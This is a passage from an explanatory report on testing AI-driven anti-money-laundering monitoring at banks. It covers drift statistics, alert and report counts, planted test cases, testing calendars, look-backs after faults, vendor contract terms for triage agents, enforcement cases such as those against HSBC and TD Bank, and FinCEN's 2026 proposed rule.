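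Changes in laundering methods are much harder to detect. Even if all 1,000 launderers at the invented bank changed their behaviour on the same day, 99.9% of customers would look the same as before. The bank may notice that fewer of its alerts lead to reports, but only if its model was catching the old method. Launderers who switch from one undetected method to another do not affect the alerts, so the bank has to look for them with below-the-line samples, planted cases and names from the police.

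Launderers who deliberately evade monitoring adapt to it. This sometimes leaves a pattern that the bank can see without confirmed outcomes, such as a cluster of deposits just below a reporting limit. Launderers can also choose the bank with the weakest controls. Da Ying Sze, who pleaded guilty in a $653 million laundering case, tried many institutions but moved most of the money through TD Bank because, by his account, its policies were by far the most permissive.

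TD Bank had no branches in Latin America, but its customers' cash withdrawals in Colombia grew by roughly 50% a year over four years, according to FinCEN. A monthly chart of withdrawals by country would have shown that growth without any information from the police.

### The population stability index

Banks often measure changes in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). A tester divides customers into bands, for example by score, and compares each band's share of customers with its share in an earlier period:

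PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is a band's old share, a is its new share, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, whether its share has grown or shrunk, so the bands can't cancel one another out.

Suppose 70% of customers used to have low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%.

| Score band | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
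|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.047 |

(The contributions add up to 0.047 before rounding.)

Practitioners usually treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The PSI here is less than half of 0.1, yet the top score band has grown by half, so 50,000 more customers at the hypothetical bank now have high scores. If alerts also grew by half, from 10,000 to 15,000 a month, the bank would need about 17 more analysts.

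The index is even less sensitive to changes among the few customers who trigger alerts. Suppose the bank uses only two bands, customers with and without an alert. If the share with an alert rises from 1% to 1.5%, the PSI is only 0.002. If a fault cuts the share from 1% to 0.1%, the PSI is about 0.02, still far below the alarm level. A bank should therefore track its number of alerts directly and use PSI for broader changes.

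Leest and colleagues point out that models often fail on small subsets of their inputs, and that overall measures miss these failures. The invented bank has about 10,000 newly opened business accounts. If a fault gave all of them the lowest possible score, no band's share of the bank's customers would change by more than about one percentage point. The bank therefore needs separate figures for such groups, and for each important input as well as the final score.

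In a small firm, chance alone can push the population stability index (PSI) high enough to suggest drift. Suppose a payment company scores 300 new customers a month and compares each month with the previous one, using ten equal bands. Even with no real drift, its PSI would exceed 0.1 in about 9% of months. The company could reduce these false alarms by using fewer bands or combining several months.

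### Other tests of a distribution

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the running totals of two distributions and takes the largest gap. In the PSI example, 70% of customers were in the low band before and 60% are now, a gap of 10 percentage points. After adding the medium band, the totals are 90% and 85%, a gap of 5. The result is therefore 10 points.

The test then checks whether chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size. With a million customers in each of two independent samples, any gap larger than about 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A large bank would get an alarm almost every month, because customers' behaviour always changes a little. The chi-squared test, which compares the number of customers in each band with the number expected, has the same weakness. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners find such tests raise too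 many alarms when nobody has defined normal variation.

Simpler measures are often easier to act on than the population stability index (PSI). For each input, the bank can record the share of blank values, the average, the largest value and the date of the latest payment. A data engineer who learns that 30% of country codes went blank on Tuesday knows where to start looking, but a PSI of 0.12 gives little indication of what went wrong.

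### Alert volumes and the share reported

A bank already counts its alerts and the reports they lead to, so it can use these counts as warning signs with little extra work. CBUAE advises firms to track both for each rule and warns that significant changes in a rule's productivity may indicate faulty data. A bank has to read the two counts together, as four possible months at the invented bank show.

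| What happened | Alerts | Reports | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% |
| A fault removes 30% of customers from screening | 7,000 | 280 | 4.0% |
| Half the launderers whom the model used to catch change methods | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Many honest customers start using a new payment app | 15,000 | 400 | 2.7% |

The bank loses 120 reports because of the fault, but the share of alerts reported stays the same, so a board that saw only precision would think all was well. When launderers change methods, the number of alerts falls by just 2%, and the change shows up in the share reported.

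Some variation is due to chance. With 10,000 alerts and a true rate of 4%, the number of reports will usually fall between about 360 and 440. The variation is proportionally much larger for individual rules. A rule that raises 50 alerts a month at the same rate will produce no reports in about 13% of months even if it is working properly. Over three months, the chance of no reports drops to about 0.2%, so the bank should judge rules that raise few alerts by the quarter.

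The share of alerts reported also depends on the analysts. TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, and in 2019 its global head of AML suggested looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous, according to FinCEN. If analysts start rushing, the share reported may fall even though the model hasn't changed. An experienced reviewer can check for this by reworking some of the month's closed alerts.

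Limited review capacity can hide drift. Nahimana and Gaba describe setting the threshold so that alerts stay within a fixed budget. In one of their scenarios, a mobile-money system handles five million transactions a day and the model raises 255 alerts. At 20 minutes an alert and six productive hours per analyst, reviewing them takes about 14 analysts. If drift raised alerts by half, the firm would need 21. A firm that cannot hire seven more will probably raise the threshold instead, which keeps the number of alerts constant but may lower recall. Such a firm should track the threshold, because a steady rise in the score needed to stay within the budget is a sign of drift.

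### Testing on later data

An out-of-time test trains a model on older data and tests it on newer data, as in real use. The usual alternative is a random split, which mixes the dates and sets aside some data for testing. The model then trains on transactions from the same weeks as those in the test, so it has already seen the latest patterns.

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) used both kinds of test on 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. It measured performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a model ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one. Jensen and colleagues used the same score for SynthAML.

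| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.9205 | 0.8579 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9021 | 0.9004 |
| Both combined | 0.9289 | 0.8898 |

The neural network, which reads transactions in sequence, ranked about 8% of pairs wrongly in the random test (a score of 0.9205) and 14% in the later one (0.8579). The first score came from a random split of the data, and the second from training on the earliest 75% of transactions and testing on the latest 25%. The experiment does not support Uddin's conversion of this fall into a loss of 1.5 to 2 percentage points a month, because it compared two versions of the model under two test designs and did not track one deployed model from month to month.

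A bank that relied on the random test would choose the neural network over gradient boosting, even though gradient boosting did better on later data and its results barely changed between the tests. The comparison uses only one card-fraud dataset, so it does not prove that boosting is more stable for detecting laundering, but it is reason to ask a supplier whether its advertised result came from later data.

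Nahimana and Gaba came closer to measuring decay by testing one trained model on three successive periods of equal length. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, was 0.048, 0.046 and 0.045, a fall of about 6%. They trained the model only once and gave no margin of error, so the fall could be due to chance. The data were artificial and covered about ten months, and they say they provide no evidence about drift over several years. The artificial launderers also could not change their methods in response to a bank closing their accounts.

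To measure decay, a bank can freeze a copy of its model and use it to score each later month's data. It then counts how many known launderers appear among the 10,000 highest scores. Using the top 10,000 every month stops a change in the threshold from affecting the result. The bank should wait several months before judging a recent period, because investigations take time and unfinished cases look innocent in the data. As with estimates of recall, the bank needs cases discovered outside the model's own alerts.

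Retraining a copy of the model on newer data helps to identify why the original misses later cases. If the copy finds many more of them, the original is out of date. If both miss them, retraining on the same kinds of data will probably not help, and the bank may need other kinds, such as trade documents.

### Choosing alarm levels

A missing payment type should always trigger an alarm. Small differences in the daily reconciliation are normal, because a payment made just before midnight may arrive the next day. These differences should disappear within a day or two, so a bank can set a small allowance for late payments and investigate anything that remains.

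Statistical checks need more tolerance for random variation. OCBC's system for finding money mules has 280 measurements. If a bank tested each of them weekly at the usual 5% significance level, it would get about 14 false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop reading them. At a 0.1% level, it would get roughly one a month, but would take longer to notice small changes.

The bank can choose a level by weighing false alarms against the faults it would miss. Suppose the invented bank's monthly alert count normally varies by about 5% (one standard deviation) around its average, and a fault suddenly removes 15% of the alerts.

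| Alarm when alerts move by more than | False alarms in two years | Chance of noticing the fault in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 or 8 | 98% |
| 10% | 1 | 84% |
| 20% | Almost none | 16% |

The 20% level is too loose. The choice between the other two depends on whether the extra customers caught justify the time spent on false alarms. If the fault affects launderers and honest customers equally, it hides about 60 reportable customers a month. The 5% level raises the chance of noticing the fault in the first month by 14 percentage points, so about eight fewer of these customers are missed on average. If each false alarm takes a day to investigate and one such fault occurs in two years, the six or seven extra alarms take about 50 hours, or six hours for each of those eight customers. Analysts normally spend 12.5 hours on alerts for every report they file, so the 5% level is a good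 use of their time.

A real bank can replace these assumptions with its own historical data. It can calculate each measure for the past two years, count how often a proposed threshold would have raised an alarm, and check whether it would have caught the faults that staff later discovered. Testers can also delete 1%, 5% and 20% of cash deposits from a copy of the data to find the smallest deletion that triggers an alarm.

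Uddin proposes retraining the neural network when its AUC stays below 0.85 for two months in a row. That threshold comes from the network's own score of 0.8579 on later data, not from how many cases a particular bank can tolerate missing, and Uddin advises banks to recalibrate it. Waiting for a second bad month reduces false alarms. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, two in a row would occur by chance 0.25% of the time. But in the invented bank's example, the extra month would let another 60 reportable customers through. A sensible compromise is to investigate after the first alarm and wait for the second before retraining.

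The comparison period also matters. If the top score band grows from 10% to 15% of customers over ten months, the PSI between one month and the next stays below 0.001. Comparing each month with a fixed starting month would show the growth. Comparing December with the previous December avoids a false alarm about Christmas shopping.

Staff sometimes need to silence an alarm while they repair something, and they should set a date to turn it back on. In 2011 TD Bank's managers paused a detection rule for large cash deposits by businesses. It stayed off for at least a decade, and FinCEN found that, as a result, the system failed to raise more than 150 alerts on one group of customers.

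## Organising the tests: who runs them, how often, and what follows a failure

A detection rule can stay switched off for ten years if nobody has the job of checking it. Every test needs someone to run it, a date, and someone who must be told the result. The bank should also decide in advance what it will do if the test fails.

The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) describes eight years of failures in transaction monitoring at HSBC's British bank, for which the regulator fined it £63.9 million. From September 2010, HSBC's maintenance guide called for staff to review detection scenarios, thresholds and the rules that suppressed alerts at least once a year, and to check some data every month. But the bank kept the same six scenarios from 2002 to 2016, and by 2016 more than three-quarters of its thresholds had not changed since 2012 or earlier.

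Part of the problem was that the schedule required more testing than anyone could do. In 2010 HSBC lacked staff who understood how the thresholds worked. A year later, an outside expert counted more than 2.8 million threshold settings and found that testing them all would be almost impossible. A bank in that position should reduce the number of settings before it sets a testing schedule.

### A testing calendar

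The invented bank, which has a scoring model, some old rules and a triage agent, could use a calendar like this.

| Test | Who runs it | How often | What triggers an extra run | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation of payments and customer records | Data engineers | Daily | A software change or a new payment type | Head of monitoring; also the compliance officer if a payment type is missing |
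| Alerts, share reported, and drift in scores and inputs | Monitoring team | Monthly | A new product or a sudden change in customer numbers | Compliance officer |
| Sample of the agent's closed alerts, with planted cases mixed in | Senior analysts, using files the validators choose | Monthly | A new version of the agent or its language model | Compliance officer |
| Laundering patterns planted in a copy of the system | Validators | Quarterly | A new model version, a threshold change or a police warning about a new method | Compliance officer and chief risk officer |
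| Sample of customers below the threshold | Senior analysts, using the validators' sample | Quarterly | A threshold change, a merger, or growth of a quarter in any product | Compliance officer and chief risk officer; the board once a year |
| Comparison of the bank's products and risks with what it monitors | Compliance staff outside the monitoring team | Yearly | A new product or country | Compliance officer and board |
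| Full validation | Validators or an outside firm | Yearly for the model and the agent, every three years for simple rules | Any material change | Chief risk officer and board |
| Check that the other tests took place and that someone acted on them | Internal auditors | Yearly | A failed test still open after its deadline | Board |

The monthly and quarterly samples take analysts about 4,080 hours a year, or 7% of the 60,000 hours they spent on alerts before the agent was introduced.

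How often to run a test depends on how quickly a fault does harm and how reliably the test finds it. If a bank runs a test every T months and the test has a chance p of catching the fault each time, the fault lasts on average

T × ( 1/p − 1/2 )

months before the bank notices. Suppose a fault hides 60 reportable customers a month. A monthly test that always catches it lets 30 through on average, and a yearly one lets 360 through. A quarterly test that catches it only half the time takes four and a half months and lets 270 through.

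One quarter's sample is too small to be reliable on its own. If analysts review 250 customers just under the threshold each quarter, they should normally find about four worth reporting. A bank that treats eight or more as a failure will have a false alarm in about 4% of quarters, but will detect a doubling of the true rate slightly less than half the time. The bank should therefore still combine four quarters for its yearly estimate of recall.

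The yearly comparison of products and monitoring guards against failures like the one at American Express. The OCC fined the company's national bank $350 million on 8 October 2026. According to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), the bank's risk assessment focused on its relatively small deposit business and paid too little attention to its main business, credit and charge cards. More frequent tests of the deposit accounts would not have corrected this. The OCC also criticised weak independent testing. Over a decade, the bank failed to promptly and fully identify and report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based laundering, which hides criminal money in the buying and selling of goods.

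### Who should judge the results

The team that tunes a model should run the routine checks, but someone outside the team should also judge whether the model works, partly because tuning makes the team's results look better than they are.

Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a model that each catch half of all laundering patterns, and tests them on the same 40 planted cases. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will catch about 26 of the 40 by luck. The team will choose that version and honestly report a detection rate of 65%. A tester with 40 new cases would find that it catches about 20. In practice the versions would share many mistakes, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the only way to measure it is to keep some cases away from the team.

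A team that tests its own model tends to plant test cases that follow the patterns it had in mind when it chose the model's measurements. If managers promised the board fewer alerts, the team also has a reason not to search thoroughly for suspicious activity below the alert threshold.

At the invented bank, the validators therefore choose the samples, keep the list of planted cases and decide whether the system has passed. They report to the chief risk officer, and their bonuses do not depend on how many analyst hours the model saves. But independence does not make up for a lack of skill. Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that internal audits at Bank of America failed to identify long-standing problems.

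A payment company with twelve employees cannot have separate teams. But its finance manager can compare the daily payment totals, because that takes no knowledge of laundering, and someone other than the person who sets the thresholds can draw the sample. Two small firms could lend each other an experienced analyst for a few days a year, with names and account numbers removed from the files. The outside validator is then needed only for specialist work, mainly testing the model after a material change.

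A small firm can also review every account in some risky groups. If it opened 200 business accounts during the year, reviewing them all at half an hour each takes 100 hours and leaves no sampling error. A small firm that grows quickly should test earlier than planned. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) describes action against Community Federal Savings Bank, where payment processing, including cross-border payments, had increased significantly since 2020.

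### Test results that changed nothing

Merrill Lynch, a broker owned by Bank of America, had good tests but for years did little about the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, fined it $7.5 million in June 2026. Merrill settled without admitting the findings.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), Merrill relied on its parent's software, which grouped related warnings and gave each group a risk score. Investigators saw only groups that scored 20 or more. If a group stayed below 20, the software dropped each of its warnings after 13 months without investigation.

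The two companies regularly sampled groups that scored below the threshold of 20. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some of these groups would lead to SARs if investigated, in some instances at a higher rate than groups above the threshold. The companies did not lower the threshold until December 2023, about 44 months later. Merrill failed to file reports on hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions.

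Regulators also criticised the thresholds of the parent, Bank of America. The OCC's *Consent Order* of December 2024 found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening an investigation, a finding the bank neither admitted nor denied. In October 2026 the OCC fined the bank $750 million, and FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty for violations between 2018 and 2025, which the bank admitted. FinCEN counted the OCC's fine towards its own, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*. The bank had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, as *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026) reports. The penalties also covered other failings, such as poor checks on foreign banks, so it is not known how much of the money was for the thresholds.

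A bank can make such delays harder by writing down which test result requires a decision. The invented bank might require the compliance officer to lower the threshold within 30 days, or explain to the board in writing why not, if the share worth reporting just below the threshold is more than half the share above it. The shares are 1.5% and 4%, so the threshold can stay. If the bank lowered it anyway, analysts would spend about 33 hours for each extra report, compared with 12.5 hours per report now. Another bank might reasonably accept the extra work and set a stricter limit.

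### When a test fails

Suppose the invented bank's supplier installs a small update on 1 October without telling anyone. In the quarterly test at the end of December, the system catches 15 of 40 planted patterns, down from 26 in September. All 11 of the newly missed patterns involve businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as car washes.

Cash-heavy businesses used to produce 400 alerts and 40 reports a month, and now produce 100 and 10. The drop did not stand out in the bank's monthly totals, which fell from 10,000 alerts to 9,700 and from 400 reports to 370, within the usual variation.

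The testers first confirm the failure. They ask the supplier to run the same 40 cases through the September version, which again catches 26. The test cases are therefore sound, and the update caused the failure. The bank limits this step to two days because people who dislike a result could otherwise dispute the test for months.

Next, the compliance officer limits the damage. The system now catches fewer than half of the planted cases, the level at which the officer had said they would switch it off. Switching it off would leave only the old rules running, so the best option is to return to the September version. If the supplier needs two weeks to do that, the bank can meanwhile lower the alert threshold for cash-heavy businesses alone. Suppose this adds 500 alerts a month, which take 250 hours to review, while lowering the threshold for every customer would add 6,000 alerts and 3,000 hours.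 The officer also stops the triage agent from closing alerts on cash-heavy businesses.

The bank then re-examines past transactions, which practitioners call a look-back. It has the supplier rescore the transactions from October to December with the September version and finds 900 alerts that the system should have raised. Analysts spend 450 hours reviewing them and find about 90 customers to report. The supplier's records show when the update was installed. Without that date, the bank would have to re-examine transactions back to the last test the system passed.

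A bank that cannot review every alert in a look-back should review a random sample. HSBC had suppressed 4.4 million alerts between 2008 and 2016, and reviewed 100,000 of them, including all those on high-risk customers. The FCA reports that this review led to 68 SARs, only five of them on high-risk customers. The other 63 came from fewer than 100,000 alerts on medium-risk and low-risk customers. If HSBC chose those alerts at random, the 4.3 million unreviewed alerts would have led to at least 2,700 more SARs, or somewhat fewer if several alerts concerned the same customer. A bank that finds most of its cases among medium-risk and low-risk customers should extend the review to more of them.

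The bank should file each late report as soon as analysts finish the case. American banks generally have 30 calendar days to file after they first detect facts that may justify a SAR, so holding all 90 reports until the end of the look-back could make some of them even later. The OCC ordered Bank of America to hire an outside consultant for its look-back. The consultant had to list every case in which the bank rejected a recommendation to file, along with the bank's reasons. A bank running its own look-back can keep the same kind of list.

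Once the supplier has repaired the update, the validators test it with the original 40 cases and 40 new ones, since the supplier may have designed the repair around the original cases. The OCC wanted Bank of America's directors to receive this kind of evidence that each remedy works. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a broker, $125 million, and Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* attributes the case largely to changes the broker promised in 2018 but did not make. Troutman, another law firm, reports that more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored as a result.

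Finally, the bank records what failed, what was decided, by whom and when, and checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere. In 2011 HSBC discovered that one rule had been suppressing every alert on personal accounts in Wales. It reviewed 89,000 alerts and filed 1,780 late reports, but could not find out why the rule existed. It did not review its other suppression rules until 2013, and by 2015 such rules were hiding 67% of the alerts its main British system generated.

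### Changing thresholds and retraining

Many failures start with a change meant as an improvement. In August 2016 HSBC introduced 15 new detection scenarios and set roughly 16,000 thresholds for them in a week. It had compared the scenarios with some 17,000 suspicious activity reports from the previous year. The scenarios covered 88% of those reports, but with the chosen thresholds they would have identified only about 10%.

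Some thresholds were far too high. Under one scenario, customers who typically spent £19,322 a month would have had to spend over £153 million in a month to trigger an alert. Others were so low that HSBC could not keep up with the alerts, even with about 650 people hired to help. The bank had put off tuning the thresholds so that it could launch the scenarios sooner. This was defensible for a few months, since the old scenarios left large gaps, but the tuning had still not gone live when the FCA's review period ended in March 2018.

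After HSBC tuned the thresholds, average monthly alerts fell from 319,127 to 164,736. The new thresholds also flagged customers whom the old ones would have missed, who made up about 13% of the retail and commercial customers with alerts. By the end of the period, HSBC had still not sampled customers below the new thresholds, so it did not know how many it continued to miss.

For any change, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same month of data and list the customers who would gain or lose an alert. The invented bank could call a change material if more than 100 customers lose their alerts, or if the new version misses any planted pattern that the old one caught.

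The supplier's September update removed the alerts for 300 customers, and the validators examined 50 of them. Finding no reportable customers among those 50 would be weak reassurance, because a sample that size would contain none about 13% of the time even if the lost alerts were as useful as the bank's average. Reviewing all 300 would take only 150 hours.

A retrained model needs the same testing even if its code hasn't changed, because the new data can change how it scores any customer. The validators need cases that neither the old nor the new version has seen in training. Some systems retrain themselves every week, too often for people to review each version. Software can instead run the planted cases on each new version and keep the old one in place if the new one does worse.

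Singapore's toolkit can help firms keep track of this work. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a practical handbook with four parts, on oversight, risk management, the life cycle of an AI system, and the skills and resources a firm needs. Linklaters summarises the 17 considerations in a companion handbook for executives, which include keeping an inventory of AI uses, preparing monitoring and contingency plans before launch, and recording changes so that staff can trace and review them. Firms are to scale the work to the risk.

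The invented bank's inventory would have one entry each for the scoring model, the rules and the agent. The agent's entry would list its owner, supplier, language model, current version and last validation date. It would also state that if the agent stops, analysts read all 10,000 alerts, starting with the highest scores. If the bank no longer employs enough analysts to do that, it can discover the shortage from the entry before the agent fails.

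### Systems the bank rents

A bank still answers for a system it rents, just as the SEC held Merrill responsible although its parent ran the software.

A bank that cannot see its supplier's code can still compare payment totals, plant test cases, sample below the threshold and run two versions side by side, because these tests need only the system's inputs and outputs. It cannot check whether the supplier built the model properly, so it should run these tests more often than it would on its own model.

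Triage agents add another company to the supply chain. The bank rents the agent from a supplier, which may rent the language model from the company that makes it. If that company updates the model, the agent may start closing different alerts even though the supplier has changed nothing.

A fixed set of old alerts can reveal this. Suppose the invented bank keeps 100 alerts that led to reports and gives them to the agent before and after an update. The old version wrongly closes 10 and the new one wrongly closes 20. The new version closes 14 alerts that the old one passed to analysts, and passes on 4 that the old one closed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven across those 18 alerts would occur only about 3% of the time. At the bank's usual volume, the new version would wrongly close about 80 reportable alerts a month instead of 40.

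The test set should also include alerts that were not worth reporting, or an agent that escalated everything would pass. Testers need to replace some of the files regularly in case the supplier tunes the agent to them. The bank can run a smaller set of 50 files every night to catch unannounced updates.

The contract determines how much of this testing is possible. Besides the list of measurements, the description of the training data and the right to plant cases, the bank should secure these terms.

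| Contract term | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Thirty days' notice of any update, including one to the language model | To test the new version before it goes live |
| Access to the old version for at least a year | To go back if the update fails, and to score past payments again in a look-back |
| Scores for every customer, with or without an alert | To draw samples from below the threshold |
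| The agent's decisions, its working and a list of the records it read | To find other alerts that it closed for the same bad reason |
| A separate copy of the system for tests | To plant cases without creating real alerts |
| Prompt warning of faults, including those found at other clients | To start a look-back early |
| Access for validators, auditors and supervisors | To let people outside the supplier check its claims |
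| The same terms from the supplier's own suppliers | To stop the language model's maker from being a gap in the contract |
| All data and past decisions in a usable form when the contract ends | To answer questions about old cases |

A small bank may not get all of these. Makers of language models retire old versions, so a supplier may be unable to promise a full year's access. The bank can then give the agent less authority, for example by letting it draft recommendations while analysts decide. This loses much of the saving, which the bank should take into account when comparing prices before signing.

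### Whether fixed schedules produce paperwork

On a fixed calendar, testing can easily become paperwork, with staff repeating a test because it is due, filing the result and learning nothing. Merrill took regular samples, but for years it did not change the threshold in response. Launderers also do not change their methods on a quarterly schedule, so a test can come too late to catch a new method, and later tests can then find nothing new for a year.

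Tests are easy to postpone or drop when managers decide when to run them. HSBC postponed tuning its thresholds when it had other work to finish, and U.S. Bank ended its below-the-line tests after they gave unwelcome results. Fixed dates matter most for tests that might embarrass the managers who would otherwise schedule them.

A sensible compromise is to test on fixed dates but vary what is tested. The validators at the invented bank run the 40 planted patterns every quarter, but each time they replace ten with new ones based on recent police warnings and cases the bank missed. They also reserve some of the analysts' sampling hours for groups that worry investigators. TRACE International reports that FinCEN took a similarly targeted approach with Bank of America, whose independent reviews must test how well its programme deals with risks such as cartels and possible drug trafficking.

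The bank can also judge the test schedule by its results. For each test, the auditors record how many faults it found, how many led to a change, and how many days passed between the result and the change. If a test has found nothing for two years, they plant a fault in a copy of the system, such as deleting 5% of cash deposits, to see whether the test detects it. If the test detects the fault, the bank may be able to run it less often. Otherwise, the bank should repair or replace the test and stop counting its past passes as evidence that the system works.

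## Moving freed-up staff time to higher-risk work

Testing uses only a small part of the time AI is expected to save. A bank can spend the rest on harder investigations, or cut jobs and keep the money.

### How much time AI frees

Most published savings come from banks, their suppliers or small experiments.

| Setting | Reported saving | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The Norwegian bank DNB | 51% fewer manual reviews | A study that tested a model at the bank |
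| HSBC, using Google Cloud's software | About 60% fewer false positives | The bank and its supplier |
| OCBC's search for money mules | 31% fewer alerts for each useful one | The bank's own one-month trial |
| Reports drafted by Co-Investigator AI | A score of 61% for time saved | Ratings by six investigators |
| Fraud analysts shown a model's score | 35% less time per transaction | An experiment with three analysts |
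| Securities regulators given AI evidence reports | Work 43% faster | A randomised experiment with 14 analysts |

None of these figures measures the hours an AML department saved over a year. Three of them count alerts or reviews, and the percentage of hours saved may be much lower because software usually removes the easy alerts first. Suppose half of a bank's alerts take ten minutes each and the other half take fifty. If software closes all the ten-minute alerts, analysts have 50% fewer alerts but only 17% less work.

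The hypothetical bank's triage agent closes 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly alerts. A supplier would call that an 80% saving, but the bank's own calculation should look more like the one below.

| Item | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Alert review before the agent | 5,000 |
| Review of the 2,000 remaining alerts, now 45 minutes each | −1,500 |
| Approval of 200 closures in advance | −100 |
| Samples for testing the model and the agent | −340 |
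| Time freed | 3,060 |

The real saving is 61%, or the work of about 20 analysts. The remaining alerts take longer on average because the agent has closed most of the simple ones.

### Where the time went

Dutch banks hired thousands of people for AML work after ING paid €775 million in 2018 and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021 to settle criminal investigations. The Dutch banking association has said the industry has about 13,000 AML staff. In 2022 the country's central bank urged banks to use technology to help them spend less effort on low-risk customers and more on high-risk ones.

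De Volksbank announced in late 2024 that it would cut 700 to 750 jobs, and a year later ABN AMRO announced 5,200 cuts by 2028. These totals cover each bank as a whole and don't show how many AML jobs were included or how many of those AI replaced. AML work may also have shrunk as banks finished clearing backlogs of old customer files, which they had hired many of the extra staff to do.

There is less evidence that banks move the freed-up time to higher-risk work. Banks often say that AI lets their analysts concentrate on complex cases, but they rarely publish how many hours analysts spent on such cases before and after the bank adopted AI.

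Even if the agent works as planned, it will miss some reportable cases, and job cuts would leave fewer analysts to find others. The invented bank's agent wrongly closes 40 reportable alerts a month, so reports fall from 400 to 360. Analysts could make up the difference by reviewing customers just under the alert threshold. This would take about 1,330 hours a month, at about 33 hours a report.

| What the bank does with the 3,060 hours | Jobs cut | Reports a month |
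|---|---|---|
| Cuts as many jobs as it can | 20 | About 360 |
| Replaces the lost reports, then cuts jobs | 11 | About 400 |
| Keeps everyone and reviews more customers | 0 | About 450 |

The middle option, cutting 11 jobs, is defensible because the bank finds as much suspicious activity as before at a lower cost, whereas cutting 20 jobs reduces its recall.

### What FinCEN proposed

American banks have also had reason to keep analysts on low-risk work because examiners might penalise them for moving people. In an AML reform passed in January 2021, Congress wrote that firms should direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and activities than towards lower-risk ones. In its first draft of a rule, in 2024, FinCEN asked more vaguely for a use of resources that "takes into account" both kinds of customer. Firms replied that this wording would not protect them from examiners,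 and no commenter supported it.

The April 2026 proposal replaced that draft and adopts Congress's formula. FinCEN calls the change an important departure from current practice and writes that it does not want regulators to second-guess a firm's reasonable decisions. Examiners would still check whether the firm allocates resources based on a sound risk assessment. They would also check whether it has failed to deal with a shortage of resources that it knows or should know about and that could stop its programme from working.

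A bank would fail the first check if it rated cryptocurrency exchanges as its riskiest customers but assigned most of its investigators to savings accounts. It could fail the second if alerts piled up unread after job cuts.

Banks with well-designed programmes would face serious action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry them out. Bank regulators would generally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. FinCEN's summary describes these changes as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance.

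The proposal also gives banks credit for useful AI. When deciding whether to act against a bank, or reviewing another regulator's plan to do so, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given the authorities highly useful information. The director would also consider innovative work with demonstrable results, including "effective use of artificial intelligence". A bank would therefore get no credit just for buying a triage agent. It would need evidence that the agent had improved its programme, which the estimates of recall and samples of closed alerts described earlier would supply. FinCEN adds that experimenting responsibly with new technology would not by itself raise a firm's risk of enforcement, and that no firm would have to use AI.

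The rule was still a proposal as of 26 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, proposed matching terms in July.

Critics of the 2024 draft mainly objected to its cost. Many thought it would add work, particularly for small firms, without making AML programmes more effective. The 2026 version addresses much of that complaint but has a different weakness, because it compares high-risk work with low-risk work and sets no minimum for either. Suppose a bank spends 1,000 hours on each, and AI halves the low-risk work. If the bank dismisses the spare analysts, the share of its hours spent on high-risk customers rises from half to two-thirds, although the number of hours stays the same. An examiner would have grounds to object only if the risk assessment showed a need for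 more work or the bank was clearly short of staff. FinCEN also links the proposal to a 2025 executive order on reducing the private cost of regulation, so it may not regard such staff cuts as a failure.

Banks could also use a low-risk label as an excuse to stop looking for suspicious activity. FinCEN warns against "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements but detect little. It also cautions firms against automatically dismissing patterns such as repeated cash deposits below the reporting limit, since the cash may come from drug sales. If a bank's tests show that a type of customer is high-risk but the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, its programme no longer counts as reasonably designed, and the limit on enforcement does not protect it. The prospect of losing that protection could discourage a bank from testing its low-risk groups at all. The requirement for independent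 testing, which would have to cover how the bank allocates resources, only partly reduces that danger.

An international review of American AML measures partly tests the case for lighter supervision. FATF (2026) sent its assessors in March 2026, before FinCEN's proposal, and published their findings on 1 December. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, an opinion piece that quotes the findings at length, reports that the country scored high or substantial on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, and that supervision of the core financial sector was among its strengths. Treasury has complained of supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Both can be right, since supervisors may catch most serious failings and still waste a good deal of banks' time. But the evaluation gives little support to the claim that the old system of bank supervision was broken.

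### Dividing the hours between queues

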